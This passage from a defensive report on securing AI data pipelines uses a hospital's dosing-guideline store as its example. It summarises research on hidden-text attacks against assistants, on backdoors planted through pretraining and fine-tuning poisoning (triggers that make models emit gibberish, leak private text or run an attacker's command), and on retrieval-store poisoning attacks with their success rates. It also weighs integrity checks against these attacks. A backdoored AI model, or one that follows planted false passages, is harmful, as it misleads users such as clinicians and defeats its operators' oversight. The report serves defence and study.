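These tests mostly involved people uploading a file to an assistant. A scheduled import is more exposed in one respect, because the person who approves a document is rarely the one who later asks about it. The test closest to a scheduled import used Notion, which stores documents and lets users choose which model answers questions about them. Two of the four models Li tried there failed on all five files in every trial. Grok 4.6 never failed, because it also used an image-reading model to look at the rendered page.

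### Comparing the text with the page

Hidden content is too common in ordinary files for a pipeline to reject every file that contains it, though that would be the simplest defence. Li examined 2,229 real Office files and found speaker notes in 71% of presentations and hidden text in 7% of Word documents. In 7% of spreadsheets, a displayed value differed materially from the stored one.

An importer can instead strip hidden content and keep the rest. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) describes a test pipeline that removes hidden or off-screen elements from web pages, along with characters with no visible width. This takes little computation, but it removes only what the software recognises as hidden, and it would not restore a missing footer or correct a number.

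Comparing the extracted text with what a reader sees covers more of these cases. *CrackedPDFs* mentions PhantomLint, a detector that looks for such differences, mainly in PDFs and web pages. For Office files, Li proposes a tool called Prism, which uses the file format's rules to work out what a reader would see. It leaves out hidden text, restores footers and applies number formats. This takes about 0.5 milliseconds per file. When the rules don't determine something, such as the reading order of boxes on a slide, Prism draws the page with two different programs, has a model read the images, and flags the page if the results disagree. That takes about 12 seconds per file.

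The slower step would often be necessary. Li's survey suggests that it would apply to about 21% of Word documents, 4% of spreadsheets and 99% of presentations. If the hospital's nightly changes included 1,000 Word documents, 500 spreadsheets and 500 presentations, the extra work would take

$$(0.21\times 1000+0.04\times 500+0.99\times 500)\times 12\text{ s}=8{,}700\text{ s}$$

or about 2.4 hours on one machine. That is feasible overnight. It would be much too slow for a connector that picks up changes every minute, unless the connector held back the presentations.

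Prism corrected all five attacks and another 28 files that Li made to test it, but its designer ran these tests. Its fast step does not yet handle hidden content in presentations, the file type in which Li found the most locations that expose hidden text. Extremely small text got past the fast step in one test, and Li has not yet tested whether the image-reading step would catch it. Visible text on the page might also mislead the model that reads the images.

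Prism can either replace a parser or check its output. As a check, it flagged 5 of 193 harmless files, or 2.6%. The hospital would probably see a higher rate, because the harmless files came from a collection for testing software. Prism flagged none of the 56 spreadsheets among them, but at the 7% rate in Li's survey, about four would have contained a materially different value. The hospital would have to review 52 of its 2,000 Office files each night at a rate of 2.6%, or 140 at 7%. Using Prism as the parser avoids this work, since the store receives the reconstructed text and nobody has to decide which version is right.

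The store would then lose useful hidden content. Speaker notes often explain a slide, and the written descriptions of images, which Li also counts as hidden, may be the only text that explains a chart. The hospital could keep this material as separate passages, label them as hidden from the normal view, and leave them out of answers about doses.

Drawing the page requires opening the untrusted file again in large programs that may have their own flaws, so the comparison needs the same isolation as the parser. If both ran on one worker, a malicious file that took over that worker could make the two results agree.

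## How many altered records it takes to change a model's answers

Any check on an import will miss some altered records, so an operator needs to know how few it takes to change a model's answers. Researchers express that number either as a count, such as 250 documents, or as a share of the data, such as 0.1%. If an attacker needs a fixed share, a larger corpus is safer because the attacker must alter more text. If a fixed count is enough, a larger corpus gives no such protection, and it adds more sources that an attacker could use.

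The number also depends on whether the records enter the training data or a retrieval store. In training, each document is one of millions that influence the model, while a retrieval system can insert a single passage word for word into the model's prompt.

### Poisoning 0.1% of a training corpus

Early work on pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the corpus. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% of which came from planted text. They then trained each model further to work as a chatbot and checked which effects of the planted text survived.

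The researchers tested four attacks, and three still worked after safety training. Two of these relied on a trigger, a string of characters chosen by the attacker. One made the models write gibberish after the trigger, and the other made them repeat private text they had received. The third needed no trigger and made models favour a chosen product or a false claim, such as that California is larger than Texas. The fourth attack, meant to make models comply with harmful requests after a trigger, failed even before safety training because the models could not reliably write coherent replies to such requests.

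Of these results, the one on false facts is closest to a wrong drug dose, but it doesn't establish the minimum needed to change a model's answers. Zhang and colleagues tested false facts only at 0.1% of the training data, which is 100 million tokens, or at least a million for each of their 100 comparisons. They tested smaller shares only for the attack that makes a model produce gibberish, which still worked clearly at 0.001%.

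Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker could fill 0.1% of the corpus they sampled, because Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of it and an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia. But the 6.5% is the snapshot study's success rate per attempt, not the share of Wikipedia that someone could alter at once. To fill 0.1% of the corpus from Wikipedia alone, an attacker would have to replace about 2.3% of Wikipedia's text, or roughly 140,000 articles of average length, which is close to the number of edits all editors make to English Wikipedia in a day.

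### The 250-document study

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a fixed number of planted documents would be enough to change a model's answers. They trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. At every size, some models were trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which earlier research had found makes the best use of computing power. At that ratio, the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Other models of the two smallest sizes were trained on half or double that ratio. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through each model's training data.

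The attack was again meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. It rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100, so the threshold for this attack lies between 100 and 250 documents.

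The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's:

$$\frac{420{,}000}{260\text{ billion}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

If the share had determined success, the attack should have weakened as the corpus grew, and it did not.

Souly and colleagues got the same result in an experiment that used less compute, where the attack aimed to make a model switch from English to German after a trigger. They resumed the training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had been trained on. When many of them fell in the same training step, the attack needed more planted examples, perhaps because the pattern has to appear in enough separate steps. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

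The researchers tested pre-trained models without the further training that chatbots receive, so the results reveal little about finished chatbots. They state that they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic further training. They also did not test the largest models. A model with a trillion parameters would be about 77 times the size of the largest one tested, a bigger jump than from the smallest model tested to the largest. The results up to 13 billion parameters give no sign that the number of altered records needed would rise sharply in larger models, but nobody has tested this.

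Making a model produce gibberish is also easier than making it give a false dose, because the false dose has to appear in an otherwise sensible answer.

### A harder aim

Work in 2026 has mostly pursued other aims instead of repeating the experiment. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether planted text could make an agent run a command the attacker chose. Agents are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The researchers pre-trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then put them through a full course of clean training.

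The researchers counted a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. When planted documents made up 0.1% of the corpus, a rare string of characters triggered the command in the largest model on 10.5% of prompts, while an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name triggered it on 92.7%. The most effective planted documents looked like normal technical prose, which makes them hard to filter out.

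They then reduced the planted text to 2,500 documents of about 200 tokens each, using only the rare trigger. Together, these contained only slightly more text than the 250 documents in the earlier study, so the table compares the experiments by tokens. All of the experiments used a rare trigger.

| Study | Aim | Planted tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 168,000 (100 documents) | Failed |
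| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 420,000 (250 documents) | Worked at every size |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish, after further training | 1 million | Clear effect |
| Hu, Hu and colleagues | Attacker's command, after further training | 500,000 (2,500 documents) | 1.4% of prompts, in one training run |
| Hu, Hu and colleagues | Attacker's command, after further training | 100 million | 10.5% of prompts |

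An amount of text that reliably produced gibberish had almost no effect on the agents, and 200 times as much text affected only about a tenth of prompts. Further training could explain part of the gap, because the agents had received it and the models in the 250-document study had not. But gibberish also survived further training in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, so the gap is probably mostly because the attack on the agents had a harder aim. The number 250 is therefore a poor guide to how many documents a subtler attack would need.

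### When the share matters

A rare trigger appears nowhere in the clean data, so adding clean data does not contradict what the planted documents teach. This may be why the number of planted documents matters so much in these experiments. But every document that gives a drug's correct dose contradicts a planted false one, so the planted share of the text on that drug may matter more than the planted share of the whole corpus. None of these studies measured this.

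The share also matters for general damage to a model. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text without any trigger and measured how much worse models became at predicting clean text. If $\epsilon$ is the corrupted share and $\Delta$ the relative rise in perplexity, their results roughly follow

$$\Delta \approx C\epsilon^{a}$$

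where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Someone who wanted to make a model worse at everything would have to corrupt a larger share of the corpus than someone planting a trigger.

Results are mixed for fine-tuning, which is later training on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that the share of planted examples mattered, rather than their number, for an attack that makes a model mention a chosen subject. A set with 2,000 planted and 3,000 clean examples had as much effect as one with 4,000 planted and 6,000 clean.

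*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that the number of planted examples and the number of clean examples both matter. In its experiments, planted examples taught models to answer someone called Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples, one model showed this behaviour when there were 500 planted examples but not when there were 400. In other runs with 1,500 planted examples, the behaviour peaked at 42% to 62% regardless of how much clean data the researchers added, up to 400,000 examples. Clean data can also help the attack. Another model, trained only on 15,000 planted examples, never showed the behaviour.

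An organisation that fine-tunes a model on its own imported records can't assume that the clean records will dilute a few hundred altered ones, or that fewer than 250 altered records are harmless.

### Getting 250 documents into a corpus

These experiments place the planted documents directly in the training data. An attacker who writes on other people's websites loses most of them on the way. At the 0.13% inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues measured for web comments, getting 250 documents into a corpus would take attempts on

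$$\frac{250}{0.0013} \approx 190{,}000 \text{ pages}$$

Allowing for a lower rate, they estimate the number at between 100,000 and 1 million, and think that software for posting comments could post that many. The filters would protect much less against someone who can edit a source that a developer imports whole. If the hospital group trained a model on its own wiki, an attacker might need only 250 edits to alter 250 pages.

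### Being fetched and being believed

An altered passage in a retrieval store can change a model's answer without changing the model itself. The search must return the passage, and the model must base its answer on it rather than on anything else it receives.

$$P(\text{answer changed}) = P(\text{fetched}) \times P(\text{adopted} \mid \text{fetched})$$

A search that returns $k$ passages will include the altered one if fewer than $k$ others score higher against the question. The total number of records does not by itself affect the result. Adding nine million abstracts about other subjects would change nothing, but a few more good passages about the drug being asked about could push the altered one out.

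The best-known attack on retrieval stores is PoisonedRAG. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) report in *TRIS* that it succeeds more than 90% of the time with five planted passages per question. Each passage contains wording that resembles the question, so that the system fetches it, and a false claim for the model to adopt. When Munir and colleagues repeated the attack on three public sets of questions, it changed 64% to 87% of the answers. Their system fetched 50 passages per question, so the five planted ones were a tenth of what the model read.

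Munir and colleagues then filtered the fetched passages before they reached the model, which cut the attack's success rate to between 3% and 14%. On one set of questions, rewording the planted passages to avoid the filter raised the success rate to 32%. A further check by a language model lowered it to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds per question. Filtering also removed some good passages. On questions that require combining several documents, accuracy stayed 16 percentage points below that of an unattacked system.

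### One passage per question

Later attacks need fewer passages. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) planted a single document for each question. The document presents the false answer as an update to the accepted one and claims that various authorities support it, much as a revised medical guideline might. This changed 61% to 91% of answers, depending on the questions and the model. PoisonedRAG changed 22% to 46% with only one document.

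On one question set, PoisonedRAG's planted documents ranked first in search more often than ToxicRAG's but changed fewer answers. A planted document came first for 90% of questions with PoisonedRAG and 47% with ToxicRAG, while PoisonedRAG changed 30% to 46% of the answers and ToxicRAG changed 86% to 91%. A check that looks only for passages with unusually high search scores could therefore miss the more effective attack. The search figures are approximate because the researchers counted any planted document, including those written for other questions.

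The main tests also used very small stores. Lu and colleagues planted one document for each of 100 questions among the clean passages in the second column.

| Question set | Clean passages | Planted share of the store | Search fetched a planted document | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | 44–47% | 100% | 86–91% |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 33% | 100% | 74–80% |
| MS-MARCO | 9,139 | 1.1% | 66% | 61–63% |

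In the first two rows, planted documents made up a third or more of the store, so the search was likely to find them. The third row is more informative because the search returned a planted document for only 66% of questions, yet the attack changed almost as many answers. This suggests that the models usually followed a planted document once they received it. In a store of 10 million records, getting a planted document retrieved could be harder than getting the model to follow it, on any subject that the store covers well.

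Lu and colleagues also added background passages to one of the small stores, bringing it to as many as 100,000 clean passages. ToxicRAG's success rate varied less with the size of the store than a rival attack's did. However, most results come from single runs, which seem to vary a lot. With what appear to be the same settings, one model gave the false answer to 88% of the Natural Questions set in the main test and 71% in another. This 17-point difference is larger than any of ToxicRAG's leads over the strongest rival attack.

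### Does dividing documents protect a store?

Critics often object that such experiments leave out the processing a real pipeline applies. Lu and colleagues requested planted documents of up to 220 words and indexed each one whole. A pipeline that cuts text into 128-token passages would split a 220-word document at least once.

The objection has some support. In *Confundo*, Hu and colleagues tested four earlier attacks on stores that divide documents. The strongest changed 54% of answers to questions about Harry Potter. Users also rarely phrase a question as the attacker expected, and rewording the questions lowered the earlier attacks' success rates by a further 40% to 50%. Someone who tested a store with these attacks might conclude that it was fairly safe.

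The researchers overcame this protection by training a small model to write texts that stay effective wherever the pipeline cuts them and however the user words the question. One text per question, averaging about 31 words, changed 88% of the answers. Rewording the questions reduced the attack's success by only about 7%, and rewording both the questions and the fetched passages reduced it to 73%. Without the training for cuts and rewording, success fell to about 60%, so this training accounts for a good part of the improvement.

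Changing the size of the passages is also a weak defence. Small passages break up long planted texts. Large passages surround a short planted text with other material, but this reduced Confundo's success only slightly.

The team also tested a whole web page from download to answer. They planted text that visitors would not see in the homepage of an invented academic, then imported the page. The system had answered 40 questions correctly from the clean page, and it could answer 2 of them from the altered page. This tests parsing and division more realistically than most experiments do, but it is a weak test of competition between records because no other page mentioned the invented person. A blood thinner appears in thousands of records, some of which would probably reach the model alongside the false one.

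Other parts of a real pipeline could still protect a store. The hospital's store, for example, could rank approved sources above others, which the stores in Confundo's main tests did not do. Confundo's attackers also chose the questions in advance.

### What this means for the hospital's store

All of these retrieval attacks add a passage and leave the correct ones in place. An attack on an import can instead replace a record, as explained in the earlier section on upserts, which may make both conditions easier to meet. If someone changes 5 mg to 50 mg in an existing guideline, the rest of the text stays the same, so its embedding should barely change and the search should still fetch it for the right questions. Replacement also removes the correct version. In the ConfusedPilot experiments, a false report alone failed because the assistant also described the genuine one. If the altered guideline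 has replaced the original, the model has no such contradiction to mention unless another source gives the dose. None of these studies tested replacement, but one altered record might be enough, even without specially written text.

In the hospital group's store of 10 million records, 250 altered records would be 0.0025% of the total and 1.25% of one night's 20,000 changes. Spread over 30 nights, they would come to about eight a night, or one in every 2,400 changes. A small random sample would probably contain none of them. The image experiment described earlier succeeded with an even smaller share of its dataset.

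The figure of 250 matters to the hospital mainly if it trains a model on these records, and even then it comes from an attack that makes a model produce gibberish. When a model answers directly from the store, one altered record per question may be enough, which is 0.00001% of the store. An alarm set to go off when 0.1% of the records looked wrong would allow 10,000 altered records. For dosing guidelines, the import needs a check that detects a change to a single record.

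## What hashes and signatures prove about an import

A hash check can detect a change to a single record, however large the store. If someone changes 5 mg to 50 mg in one of the hospital group's 10 million records, that record's hash changes, although the edit would never show up in an average over the whole store. The check needs an earlier hash that the importer trusts, and a mismatch shows that the record has changed, but not who changed it or which dose is right.

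The other tools in this family are just as narrow.

| Tool | What a successful check establishes | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The bytes are the same as when someone took the hash | Who took it, and whether the content was true |
| Signature | Someone with a particular secret key signed these bytes | Whether that person was the key's rightful owner |
| Signed manifest | These records belong to one import, and none is missing | Whether the publisher has since issued a newer one |
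| Merkle tree | One record belongs to a published whole | Whether the rest of the whole is complete |
| Transparency log | A release is on a list that others can inspect | Whether anyone has inspected it |

### Signed manifests

A publisher could sign every record separately, but then an importer would not notice a missing record. A signed manifest lists the hash of every record in the import under one signature, so a missing record leaves an unmatched line. For the hospital's 20,000 nightly changes, the SHA-256 hashes would take up 640 KB.

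The manifest has to list identifiers and deletions as well as hashes. Otherwise, someone could file a genuine passage under the wrong record and every hash would still match, or hold back a deletion marker unnoticed. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis describe a manifest that marks each passage as new, a replacement or a deletion. They also want it to include the exact version and settings of the embedding model.

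Even a complete manifest with a genuine signature can be the wrong one to load. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) describes a test of two verifiers on a Raspberry Pi 5 that received packages of text for a retrieval store. One verifier checked only the signature and hashes, while the other also checked version order, expiry dates and revoked keys (keys their owner has withdrawn).

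| Package | Signature and hashes only | With the added checks |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and newer | Accepted | Accepted |
| Older than the installed one | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Validly signed, with false content | Accepted | Accepted |

The added checks resemble those of The Update Framework, described earlier.

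### Merkle trees

Suppose a publisher releases a million records and a clinic needs only one of them. To check that record against an ordinary manifest, the clinic would have to download about 32 MB of hashes. With a Merkle tree, it could do the same check by downloading a few hundred bytes.

To build the tree, the publisher hashes each record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the results until a single hash remains, called the root, and signs only the root. With eight records, numbered 0 to 7, a clinic that has record 0 needs three more hashes: that of record 1, the combined hash of records 2 and 3, and the combined hash of records 4 to 7. It then computes

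$$R' = H(H(H(h_0 \,\|\, h_1)\,\|\, h_{2\text{–}3})\,\|\, h_{4\text{–}7})$$

where $\|$ means joining two hashes end to end. If $R'$ equals the signed root, record 0 belongs to the release. If someone has altered the record, $h_0$ changes, and so does every hash above it up to the root.

Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. A release of about one million records ($2^{20}$ = 1,048,576) needs 20 hashes. Each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so the proof takes

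$$20 \times 32 = 640 \text{ bytes}$$

For the hospital's 10 million records, a proof would need at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes.

Real proofs tend to be larger. In *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments*, Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal (2026) built a tree over 10,000 log entries. Most of the proofs they sampled contained 14 hashes, which should take 448 bytes, but the average size was 1,006 bytes, probably because the software stored each hash as labeled text. At about 22 milliseconds per proof, generating proofs for a night's 20,000 changes would take a little over seven minutes. The software detected every entry that the researchers altered, as expected, since any change to an entry changes the root.

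All of this depends on a trustworthy root, because an attacker who can change both the records and the root can build a new tree. Yağız and colleagues therefore assume that the root is stored where the attacker can't change it, such as in a secure hardware module or a remote store that only accepts additions. The hospital would gain little from the tree if it kept the root in the same database as the records, under the same password.

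A proof for one record also doesn't show whether the publisher sent everything else. The clinic could confirm that the passage with the dose is genuine without learning that the next passage contains a warning about kidney patients. An importer with the whole release can rebuild the tree and check that nothing is missing.

### Transparency logs

A dishonest publisher, or an intruder who has the publisher's signing key, could sign two versions of the same release and send the altered one only to the hospital. The signature, the hashes and the Merkle proofs would all be valid.

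A transparency log is meant to expose this. It is a public list where anyone can see what has been added, and its operator should not be able to remove anything unnoticed. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021) specify such logs for the certificates that web browsers use to identify websites, and note that the same mechanism could log any kind of binary data.

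For a dataset, the publisher would add the root of each release to the log, and the hospital would refuse any release whose root was not in the log. An attacker would then have to log the altered version too, and anyone reading the log could see two roots for what should be one release.

The log is itself a Merkle tree, and new entries go at the end. A client that saved last month's root can ask for a consistency proof, which shows that the log still begins with the entries it had then, in the same order. According to Laurie and colleagues, the proof needs at most $\lceil \log_2 n\rceil + 1$ hashes for $n$ entries. For about a million entries, the maximum is 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

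But the log operator can also cheat by showing the hospital one list and everyone else another, and each list could pass its own consistency checks. Clients can catch this by comparing the signed roots they received, a practice called gossip. The specification doesn't define how to do this, and it recommends treating each log as a trusted third party. To confirm that they all received the same dataset, clients must therefore either compare roots or trust the operator.

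Someone also has to read the logs. Laurie and colleagues state that a log relies on interested parties, such as website owners, to look for bad certificates and does not detect them itself. A widely used training corpus would probably attract people to check its log, but a small guideline library with a dozen customers might have only its own staff.

Inspection can also come too late. A log's operator commits to including each entry within a set time, and the log may show clients a root as old as that limit. A bad entry can therefore be in use for up to twice the limit before anyone can inspect it. If the limit were one day, the hospital could answer questions from a bad release for up to two days before the entry became visible.

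### Content that was false before anyone signed it

In the Raspberry Pi test, the package with false content was newer than the installed one, had not expired and carried the publisher's current signature, so both verifiers accepted it. The false passages appeared for all 30 questions they targeted and filled an average of 2.9 of the 3 places in the prompt. The number of correct answers fell from 30 to 0.

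The device also ignored passages with a search score below 0.50, but this didn't help because the false passages restated the questions and scored 0.80 on average. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* concludes that trust in the content has to be established before signing, through curation, records of origin and adversarial testing.

The drop to zero is probably worse than the hospital would see from one wrong dose in an otherwise ordinary document, because these passages imitated the questions and left almost no room for correct passages. The verifier result is more general. Both verifiers accepted the passages, and they would have accepted any other false statement, including a false edit captured in a Wikipedia export or an honest mistake by a guideline's author.

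### A writer with a valid key

If an intruder steals the key that signs the hospital's guidelines, every signature the intruder makes with it will be valid, and the importer will have no cryptographic reason to reject them.

The publisher can limit the damage from a stolen key by giving different keys different powers. In the packages that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis study, one key is enough to add a passage, but replacing or deleting an existing one requires signatures from several editors. If the hospital required two of its three senior pharmacists to sign any replacement of a dosing guideline, a thief with only one of their keys could not replace it. The researchers tried 12 attacks on the structure of updates, and their combined checks, including the requirement for several editors' signatures, rejected all of them.

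A thief with the key for additions could still add a passage that claims to update the dose. The experiments with single planted documents showed that a model may follow such a passage even when the original is still in the store. To guard against this, the hospital would have to require several signatures for additions on sensitive subjects as well, or rank new passages below approved guidelines.

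A transparency log gives the real publisher a chance to notice releases it never made. It helps less if an intruder works inside the publisher's normal release process, because the log then shows only one release, which everyone expects.

Once the publisher discovers the theft, it can revoke the key, but the hospital still has to decide which records signed with that key to keep. It can't rely on the dates in the records, because a thief can sign a record with any date. If a log timestamped each record on arrival, the hospital could keep the records logged before the theft and recheck the rest. If nobody knows when the theft happened, the hospital may have to recheck every record signed with the key.

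### A record that has legitimately changed

A hash mismatch shows that a dose has changed, but not whether it was corrected or falsified. If the source signs its revisions, the importer can accept the new version based on its signature and discard the old hash. Otherwise, the importer has to guess whether the change is legitimate, as with the changed images described earlier.

Software that compares the two versions may miss a bad change. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested whether a small model that classifies whether one text contradicts another could catch updates that silently change a fact. It scored 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The model tended to classify a near-copy with one altered fact as agreeing with the original, so it rated the most dangerous edits as the least suspicious.

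A simpler signal, which flags any update that nearly duplicates existing text, scored 0.998 in an exploratory test, but completely rewording the passage defeated it. It would probably flag a change from 5 mg to 50 mg, but it would also flag the correction back to 5 mg. It is therefore reasonable to use it for choosing which changes a pharmacist reads, but not for deciding which ones to accept.

### What the 2025 government guidance covers

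The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helped write the NSA guidance of May 2025. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA urges defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance.

The guidance also recommends signing a dataset when it is imported. Later changes should be added to the database as new entries, with a note of what changed, so that the old version remains. A separate signed record of the data's origins should accept only additions, so that no single party can manipulate the data undetected. Before each training run, the developer should verify the database's certificate and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database.

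The guidance also recommends quantum-resistant signatures for data used in training, fine-tuning and other processes that affect a model's parameters. These signatures should remain secure even against a quantum computer that could break today's common methods. The guidance as a whole covers data used to operate AI systems, but this recommendation doesn't strictly apply to a retrieval store, because the store doesn't affect the model's parameters. The hospital would have to decide for itself to extend the recommendation to its store.

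| Case | What the guidance recommends | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Content false before signing | Check data before import, and ask suppliers to certify that it contains no known compromised data | How to find false content that nobody has reported |
| A valid key in the wrong hands | Have people sign their own changes, and keep a record that accepts only additions | How to stop the change, and what to do about a stolen key |
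| An honest record that changed | Sign the revision, or discard downloaded web data that fails its hash check | How to keep honest changes from sources that don't sign |

False content is the largest gap in these checks. In its guidance, the NSA describes filtering web-scale training data as a best-effort task for which it is impractical to prescribe precise methods. It also warns that content credentials, which are signed details of a file's origin and edits, don't by themselves show whether the content is true.

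Signing at import can make false content look more reliable, because a wrong dose will then pass every later integrity check. The hospital should treat its signature as a record of when the content was imported, not as approval of it.

The guidance does not discuss embeddings, where a valid signature can be misleading in a different way.

### Vectors that do not match their text

A pharmacist can approve and sign a passage from a dosing guideline, but the search system finds the passage by its vector. If the signature covers only the text, someone with write access to the vector store can replace the vector and the signature will still be valid. The text would still be correct, but searches about the drug might never return it.

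*VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) surveyed the documentation of seven vector stores: Qdrant, Pinecone, Weaviate, Milvus, Chroma, pgvector and the FAISS library. None had a built-in way to check the integrity of vectors, detect unusual ones on arrival or prove where a vector came from. Most offered encrypted connections and login controls. The survey covers only built-in features, so it does not show how many operators have added their own checks.

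Wanger proposes a defence called VectorPin. The service that computes an embedding also signs a short statement containing a hash of the text, a hash of the vector and the name of the embedding model. A later check can distinguish an altered vector from an altered text or an unexpected model. The operator can run the check whenever a search returns a passage, or on the whole store every night.

VectorPin would catch the swapped vector, because someone who steals a database password doesn't have the signing key. It would not catch an attacker who steals the key, controls the embedding service or alters the text before the service embeds it. Wanger acknowledges all these limits.

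The basic statement also isn't tied to a particular record, so someone could copy a text, its vector and its signed statement to another record and the check would pass. An optional field for the record's identifier prevents this. Even with that field, last year's version of a guideline would pass under its own identifier unless the importer also checked version numbers.

VectorPin uses Ed25519, a common signature method that lacks the quantum resistance the NSA advises for training data. This seems a minor weakness for a nightly import, because forging a signature would require a quantum computer that nobody is known to have, and the hospital could re-sign its records with a newer method later.

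### What a tolerance gives away

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis consider the case that VectorPin leaves open, in which the signer is dishonest or compromised. The text passes review and the signature is valid, but the vectors are wrong. The importer can detect this only by recomputing the vectors from the text.

A recomputed vector rarely matches the original exactly, because processors differ in the order they add numbers and how they round them. One solution is to accept any vector close enough to the original. Researchers have calculated how much this tolerance weakens the check.

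Take a question for which the search correctly ranks the right passage first. Let $\theta_g$ be the angle between the question's vector and that passage's vector, and $\theta_c$ the angle to the closest wrong passage. The margin is

$$m = \theta_c - \theta_g$$

If the check accepts any vector within an angle $\alpha$ of the recomputed one, a dishonest signer can shift the wrong passage's vector by up to $\alpha$ towards the question. This can put the wrong passage first whenever the margin $m$ is smaller than $\alpha$. An operator can measure the share of questions exposed, without running an attack, by using honest vectors and a list of real questions to find how many have margins below $\alpha$.

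Margins were small. On a standard set of questions, half were below 5.2° with one embedding model and below 7.4° with another. Even a required cosine of 0.999 still allows a shift of 2.6°, which exposed 25% of questions with the first model and 17% with the second. Those figures fell to 4.5% and 2.3% when the attacker was assumed to know the passage but not the exact wording of the question.

An exposed question may be harmless because the closest wrong passage may be nearly as good as the right one. At the smallest tolerances, many exposed questions involved exact duplicates. Each question would also need its own altered vector.

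To measure harm, the researchers took 100 questions and, for each one, added a passage with a misleading vector that falsely claimed the requested information was not in the collection. Without any check on vectors, the passage reached the model every time. When the check required a cosine of 0.999, the passage reached the model for 2% of questions, and correct answers fell only from 75% to 74%.

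The outcome was much worse with a tolerance loose enough for embedding models that run in 8-bit arithmetic, which takes less computation but is less exact. Untampered 8-bit vectors differed so much from full-precision ones that the check had to allow an angle of 25.3° between them. The false passage then reached the model for 94% of questions, and correct answers fell to 39%. A strict tolerance is therefore moderately useful, but only where untampered vectors agree closely enough to allow it.

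### Why the comparison fails for compressed stores

Large stores often compress their vectors to save memory, which changes the vectors' values. An audit that compares stored vectors with recomputed ones has to allow for the largest change that compression alone causes, or it will raise false alarms. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured that change for five formats, using five document collections and two embedding models.

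| How the store keeps each vector | Largest honest change | Questions exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 0.03° | 0–5% |
| 8-bit numbers | 0.35–0.56° | 2–15% |
| 4-bit numbers | 5.8–9.6° | 55–89% |
| Product quantisation | 23–40° | 99.7–100% |
| Only the sign of each number | 41–47° | 100% |

Product quantisation cuts a vector into short pieces. For each piece, the store keeps only the index number of the most similar entry in a codebook, which is a fixed list of typical pieces. This saves a lot of space, but the rebuilt vector can point up to 40° away from the original. The typical margin between a right and a wrong passage is only a few degrees, so an audit that tolerates a 40° difference gives almost no protection.

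The researchers confirmed this on a FAISS index of 57,638 documents. They altered stored vectors for 60 questions, and every altered vector passed the audit. The document they were promoting ranked first for 25% of the questions, far below the 100% in the table. The rate was lower partly because a real attack can use only entries that exist in the codebook, and partly because the researchers promoted documents that initially ranked lower. They present the 25% as proof that the attack is possible, and a more skilful attack might succeed more often.

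### Checking the stored codes

The importer can solve this by comparing the compressed codes themselves. It recomputes the embedding from the text, compresses it with a codebook from a trusted source and checks whether the codes match the stored ones. Compression error doesn't matter because the importer never has to rebuild the vector.

Rounding can still cause a few differences even when the publisher is honest. Suppose a format switches from code 7 to code 8 at a value of 0.5. If the importer computes 0.4999999, another machine might have computed 0.5000001 and stored an 8. The importer therefore accepts either code when its own value is very close to a boundary. If its value is 0.3, it accepts only the 7. It uses only its own values, not the publisher's, to determine which entries are borderline.

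The importer then overwrites the accepted codes with its own. Without this step, a dishonest publisher could choose the more useful code at each borderline entry. In the tests, that choice exposed at most 0.16% of questions when the borderline zone was no wider than necessary. If the importer skipped the comparison and overwrote everything, it would repair a tampered store, but nobody would learn that a writer had tampered with it.

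This check caught all 60 altered documents in the FAISS test. It also accepted every honest vector in samples computed on a desktop, an Apple laptop and a Raspberry Pi. The coarsest formats, which make an audit by tolerance useless, were the easiest to check by code, because a small rounding difference rarely moves a value into another step. Without the allowance for borderline values, at least 99.995% of honest vectors matched exactly with product quantisation, and between 91% and 99.4% did with 8-bit numbers.

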